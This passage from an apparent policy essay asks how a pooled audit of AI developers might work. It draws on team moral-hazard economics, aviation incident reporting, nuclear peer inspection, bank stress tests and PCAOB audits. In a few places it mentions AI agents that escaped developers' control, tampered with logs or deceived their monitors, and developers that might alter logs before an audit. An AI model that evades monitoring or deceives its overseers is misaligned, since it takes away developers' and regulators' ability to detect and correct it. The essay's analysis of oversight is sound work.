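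California and OpenAI are now disputing the cause in court. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" over safety, according to CBS News, and alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped. NPR reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

Part of OpenAI's defence is that every major developer has the same problem, and pooled data could test this. If an auditor counted losses of control in the same way at five developers and divided each count by that developer's number of test runs, it could show whether OpenAI's rate was unusual. A high rate would support the state's case, although the auditor would have to check whether OpenAI had found more incidents because it searched its records more thoroughly. An ordinary rate would show that the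 problem was common, but each company could still be at fault. Anthropic's incidents, for example, began with an error in a supplier's environment that also affected Meta, but Anthropic acknowledged that it could have checked for internet access before the tests, monitored them as they ran and read the transcripts more carefully afterwards.

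## What other industries show about candour and accountability

An overseer that can't tell which developer caused an incident may still influence all of them by holding each one accountable for the group's total. Economists have studied when this works. Aviation, nuclear power, banking and auditing have instead tried to get honest information from companies by controlling who learns the names of those involved.

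### Rewards and penalties for the group

Suppose Larkspur and Fenwick build a monitoring tool together and split the income equally. Each can put in a year of good engineering, which costs it $6 million and adds $10 million to the income. Neither can see how hard the other works. Larkspur would spend $6 million and get back only $5 million, so it doesn't do the work. Fenwick reasons the same way and they earn nothing, although each would have made $4 million if both had worked.

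Splitting the income differently wouldn't help. If the income comes in $10 million short, nobody knows which company slacked. To deter both, their contract would have to cut each one's share by at least $6 million, or $12 million in all, but the cuts can total only the $10 million that is missing. The economist Bengt Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that teams in general have this problem. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof that however a team shares out the whole of its output, if every member puts in the best level of effort, at least one can gain by changing theirs alone.

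The solution is to stop dividing all the income between the companies. An outsider could pay each company $9 million if the income reaches $20 million and nothing if it falls short. A company that slacks then saves $6 million but loses $9 million. The outsider keeps whatever is left, including the whole $10 million if only one company did its work. The arrangement is fragile because neither company can reach the target alone, so if Larkspur expects Fenwick to slack, it has no reason to work either.

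A joint report that embarrasses the industry as a whole has much the same effect as the equal split. A developer that spends money on safety pays the full cost but gets only part of the improvement in the group's reputation.

Kathleen Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, applied Holmstrom's idea to pollution from farms, in work she later published as a journal article in 1988. A regulator can measure the pollution in a river but can't cheaply monitor every farm beside it, and the weather also affects the result. Segerson proposed charging each farm according to the pollution in the river, whoever caused it. If x is the measured pollution and x̄ is the target, farm i pays:

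- tᵢ × (x − x̄) + kᵢ when pollution is above the target
- tᵢ × (x − x̄) when it is at or below the target, which makes the payment a subsidy if pollution is below it

Here tᵢ is a charge per unit and kᵢ is a fixed penalty. The regulator can use either one alone or combine them.

The same scheme could apply to incidents at AI developers. Suppose Larkspur and Fenwick would each have 15 incidents a year without care and 5 with it. Care costs each of them $6 million, every incident does $1 million of harm, and the target is 10 incidents in total. The table compares splitting the bill for the excess incidents with charging each company the whole bill. Its figures are in millions of dollars and include the cost of care.

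| | Incidents | Split bill: Larkspur | Split bill: Fenwick | Whole bill each: Larkspur | Whole bill each: Fenwick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only Fenwick careful | 20 | 5 | 11 | 10 | 16 |
| Neither careful | 30 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

If the companies split the bill, Larkspur saves $1 million by being careless, and Fenwick then saves $1 million by being careless too. If each company pays the whole bill, being careful is cheaper for each of them, whatever the other does. The regulator doesn't have to find out which company caused the harm.

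A fixed penalty can also work, because luck affects the total and more care always improves the odds of staying within the target. If spending $6 million on care raises a company's chance of avoiding the penalty by 30 percentage points, the spending is worthwhile for any penalty above $20 million.

### Objections to charging everyone

In the middle row of the table, Fenwick does everything right and still pays $10 million for Larkspur's carelessness. Segerson accepts that neither the charge nor the penalty alone compensates careful polluters. She suggests combining them and setting different rates for different polluters, but to reward the careful ones, a regulator must know who they are. It must also estimate what care costs, how much harm the pollution does and how each polluter affects the total. Segerson counts these information requirements as a disadvantage. Nobody has good estimates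 of the equivalent quantities for AI agents that tamper with logs.

Segerson also assumed that polluters care only about their average costs. A small developer might worry much more about one ruinous bill that it could do nothing to prevent. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that Holmstrom's solution does not generally work when team members dislike risk. The paper also examined a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when results are poor. This contract can achieve the best outcome in more circumstances than any other that shares out all the money, but it would be hard to defend in a safety law.

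Companies may also collude. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, tested group taxes with people playing the polluters. Emissions were close to the ideal level when the players couldn't communicate, but fell well below it when they could, which means the players spent more on cutting pollution than the cuts were worth. In the example, preventing one incident spares the public $1 million of harm but saves the two companies $2 million between them, so together they would gain by spending up to $2 million on it. Suter and colleagues found that a regulator could correct for this by rescaling the tax.

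Collusion would probably be much worse among AI developers, because Segerson's regulator measures the river itself, while an agency that counts AI incidents relies mostly on the companies to report them. If Larkspur hides an incident, it saves itself and Fenwick $1 million each, so Fenwick has no reason to complain. A group charge therefore rewards concealment unless an auditor can find incidents independently.

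It does give the companies one useful incentive, which is to help each other prevent incidents. Fenwick pays less when Larkspur has fewer incidents, so it gains by explaining to Larkspur how to fix a faulty monitor.

Finally, the charge has to be compulsory. Segerson noted that a farmer can escape a tax only by giving up farming. A developer in a voluntary pooled audit can avoid the charge by withdrawing, and careful developers would have the most reason to withdraw because they pay for everyone else.

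### Aviation: confidential reports from individuals

On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA flight approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and just missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

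The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that a regulator could not be the one to receive the reports, and suggested NASA, which had aviation experts and no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but the increase strongly suggests that people care who receives their reports.

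Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report to ASRS. According to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the sender to clarify details. The staff then remove identifying information, return the part of the form with the sender's name, and destroy the original. They also combine reports of the same event into one database record, which avoids some of the double counting that could affect AI incident totals.

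Reporters get something in return. If the FAA finds out about a violation by other means, it won't fine the person or suspend their certificate, provided that they:

- broke the rule inadvertently
- sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have
- had no violation in an FAA enforcement case in the previous five years

The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The FAA waives the punishment, but it can still investigate and record that the person broke the rule.

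ASRS has now received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts about hazards to organisations that can fix them. In one case, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might have missed in bad weather. But NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, and *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA doesn't verify the reports.

The reports are a poor measure of how safe flying is. The FAA cautions that they represent only a portion of all incidents, that some groups are keener to report than others, and that some people may report mainly to protect themselves. The yearly count fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic that year, so the drop isn't evidence that pilots became more careful. ASRS staff call the number of accidents they have prevented "unknowable". The best evidence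 for the system is the specific hazards it has found and its influence on rules such as the ban on unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments.

A similar scheme for employees of AI developers would face two difficulties. First, removing names would protect them less. Once NASA has removed the names from an ASRS report, thousands of pilots could usually have written it, but perhaps only a dozen people could describe a fault in one developer's internal monitoring. Second, the FAA can offer pilots immunity because it has penalties to waive, whereas an AI engineer holds no licence and mainly fears losing their job. The scheme would therefore have to protect engineers from their employers.

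### Aviation: pooled data from airlines

The FAA's other system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), is closer to a pooled audit. Since 2007 airlines have contributed aircraft recorder data and confidential reports from their staff. They remove the names of crew and company before sending this information to MITRE, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA. An executive board that includes the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions must approve every analysis.

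Almost the whole industry has joined ASIAS. It began with 11 airlines and had 44 by 2013, according to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the US transport department's inspector general. One benefit of joining is that an airline can compare its own record with combined figures for similar airlines, without seeing any competitor's data.

Even so, the data had large gaps. The 44 airlines accounted for 95% of scheduled commercial operations, but ASIAS had recorder data for only about 41%. It had none for some types of aircraft that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year. One airline captured only 60% to 75% of its data each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download it. Airlines also sorted staff reports into inconsistent categories, which MITRE had to standardise.

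FAA inspectors could not use the confidential data to oversee airlines, and most never saw it. About 70 FAA accounts had access, mainly for people who helped run ASIAS or worked on its studies. Among inspectors and analysts who knew of the system, 74% told the inspector general that national trends would improve their oversight. They wanted combined trends, without airlines' names, so that they could check whether a problem found elsewhere also existed at the airline they oversaw. The FAA promised to provide trends by 2010, then moved the date to 2015. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still did not have them, although ASIAS by then covered 99% of operations.

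An FAA official, Clayton Foushee, defended the secrecy as necessary to get the data from airlines, according to The Washington Times (2013). Foushee credited ASIAS with helping to bring about 16 major safety initiatives. But the inspector general found that only five of the 76 safety measures a joint government and industry team had identified since 2007 resulted from confidential ASIAS data. One of the five aimed to reduce false terrain warnings, which ASIAS had first studied in Northern California and then found elsewhere in the country, a pattern no single airline could easily have seen.

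### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Jennifer Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, set out what investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which she chairs, found in the data that already existed:

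| Source | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Airline pilots' confidential reports in ASIAS | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024 |
| An FAA system that flags risky traffic | An average of 390 occasions a month when the two came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically |
| Radar data for two helicopter routes | An average of 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet |

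Pilots reported only a small share of the dangerous encounters. They filed about 18 reports a year, while the radar recorded about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet on those two routes alone.

Some organisations that needed the data couldn't get it. The airline whose jet crashed belonged to ASIAS but had no access to the measurements of how close aircraft had come to each other. The army didn't take part in ASIAS and had no programme of its own for monitoring its helicopters' flight data. Helicopter operators often didn't know that they had triggered collision warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

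But the FAA's air traffic organisation had access to nearly all of the data and missed the risk too. Its automated system produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them largely for compliance with the rules and classified none as a near collision. After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the airport had proposed moving the helicopter route, but the FAA didn't adopt the proposal.

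Pilots and controllers had reported the danger repeatedly, so more candour would not have solved this problem. The FAA lacked a standard measure of "too close", a way to tell both parties about an encounter promptly, and managers who acted on what their staff told them. The NTSB has recommended an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of such encounters.

Aviation had several advantages that AI oversight lacks. There were dozens of airlines, so a single one was hard to identify in pooled data. Radar could measure distances without anyone's cooperation, and the regulator could close a route. Investigators could also go back to the raw data after the crash, which would be impossible if an intermediary for AI developers kept only published totals.

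### Nuclear power: private grades and shared losses

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, US nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant roughly every two years. INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but the companies' chief executives hear them at an annual meeting, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face the others.

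Poor grades also cost companies money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the companies own jointly, takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. Federal law also imposes a group charge somewhat like Segerson's. If an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute, up to a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Careful companies therefore have a strong reason to want careless ones inspected.

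Peer pressure has sometimes failed until the regulator stepped in. INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's top executives left the following year. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, that its influence depended on the NRC's power to intervene.

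The NRC inspects plants itself and publishes its findings with the plants named, so the public doesn't rely on INPO's secret grades. A campaign group used freedom of information law to request safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them, partly because companies might otherwise stop providing such reports. The public could therefore read the NRC's published findings but not INPO's reports, which may have been franker.

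Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after 1979, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules and companies improved their equipment and training. INPO's system missed at least one serious fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had visited the plant while the damage was developing.

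The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing AI developers have to INPO, but it doesn't grade its members. Introducing grades would be harder for the Forum than it was for INPO. In 1979 most nuclear companies were regional monopolies, so a company could show a neighbour its worst faults without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers. They also share fewer losses. Another reactor accident could have turned the public against every plant in the country, whereas an AI developer might gain customers from a rival's accident. Stricter laws after an accident would affect all developers, and this may happen in California after the Hugging Face attack. But no developer has to help pay for damage caused by another, as it would under a compulsory insurance pool.

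### Banks: from totals to names

The financial crisis produced an unusually direct comparison between aggregated and attributed findings. In May 2009 US regulators published stress test results for the 19 largest banks, estimating each bank's losses in a severe recession. They named the ten that needed more capital, about $75 billion in total, and gave them six months to raise it. The Treasury offered to supply the money if investors would not.

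In October 2009, European supervisors published only combined stress-test results for 22 banks. The banks could lose almost €400 billion in the bad scenario, but their average capital ratio (capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) would stay above 8% and no bank's ratio would fall below 6%. An investor who doubted a particular bank learned very little about it and couldn't check whether the supervisors had been too lenient with it.

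Europe changed its approach within a year, and in July 2010 supervisors published stress test results for 91 named banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. The two largest Irish banks passed, yet by November Ireland needed an international rescue, mainly because of its banks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the next test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue three months later.

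The 2010 bank stress test was weak even though supervisors published the results by bank name. They applied losses on government bonds only to bonds that banks held for trading, although banks held most of theirs for the long term. Because the banks were named, outsiders could still see which ones had wrongly passed. In 2011 supervisors also published about 3,000 figures for each bank, so analysts could apply harsher assumptions of their own.

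Studies of share prices suggest that investors learned something from stress test results that named individual banks. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) found that investors had largely worked out in advance which US banks would need capital, but not how much. Shares in banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls fell. *Supervisors as Information Producers* (Petrella and Resti, 2013) found that the 2011 European results also gave investors new information. These price changes don't show that banks became safer.

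A pooled audit of AI developers would cover about as many companies as Europe's 2009 bank stress test and publish the same kind of results. But bank supervisors could compare every bank on one agreed measure, its capital ratio, and could make a weak bank raise more capital. There is no equivalent measure of how likely a developer is to lose control of its agents. A bank that failed the test also had a clear remedy with a known cost, and in the US the promise of public money made it safer to name the banks that needed it. A developer whose model deceives its monitors may not know how to fix the problem, however much it spends.

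### Audit firms: twelve months to fix a fault

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States and publishes a report on each firm by name. The public part describes faults in particular audits but identifies each client only by a code such as "Issuer A". Another part contains criticisms of the firm's quality controls, such as how partners supervise their staff. By law, the PCAOB must keep those criticisms secret if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report.

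If the same rule applied to AI, an auditor might tell Larkspur that nobody checks changes to its monitoring settings. The criticism would stay private if Larkspur introduced a check within a year. Otherwise, the regulator would publish it with Larkspur's name. Larkspur could therefore be frank with inspectors without immediate embarrassment, but would still have a deadline for fixing the problem.

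The threat seems to have some effect. Nagy (2014), in *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation*, found that audit firms lost market share after the PCAOB released such criticisms. That gives firms a reason to fix faults in time, but the finding doesn't show how many repairs happened because of the deadline. Since the PCAOB decides in private whether a repair is good enough, outsiders also can't tell whether a firm improved or only satisfied a lenient inspector.

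Publication can be very slow. The PCAOB first released these criticisms for one of the four largest firms, Deloitte, in October 2011. They came from a report completed in May 2008 on a 2007 inspection. By the time they were released, a client could not have known whether they still described the firm. An AI developer might replace its leading model several times in that period, so a rule for AI would need a deadline of weeks or a few months, and a shorter one for faults that could cause immediate harm.

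Firms can also cheat on inspections. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB. Former KPMG staff had used stolen PCAOB information to find out which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and had revised the records of those audits beforehand. A developer that knew which logs an auditor would read could similarly alter them in advance.

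The small number of AI developers wouldn't prevent a scheme like this. Four firms audit most large US companies, but that isn't a problem for the PCAOB because it doesn't try to hide which firm it has inspected. The PCAOB's scheme also doesn't depend on shared losses. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its rivals took over many of its clients. But the PCAOB does need power over firms that would prefer not to cooperate. It can demand documents, fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies, and it inspects against written auditing standards. METR can do none of this to a developer, and a contract that promised publication after 90 days would bind only the developers willing to sign it.
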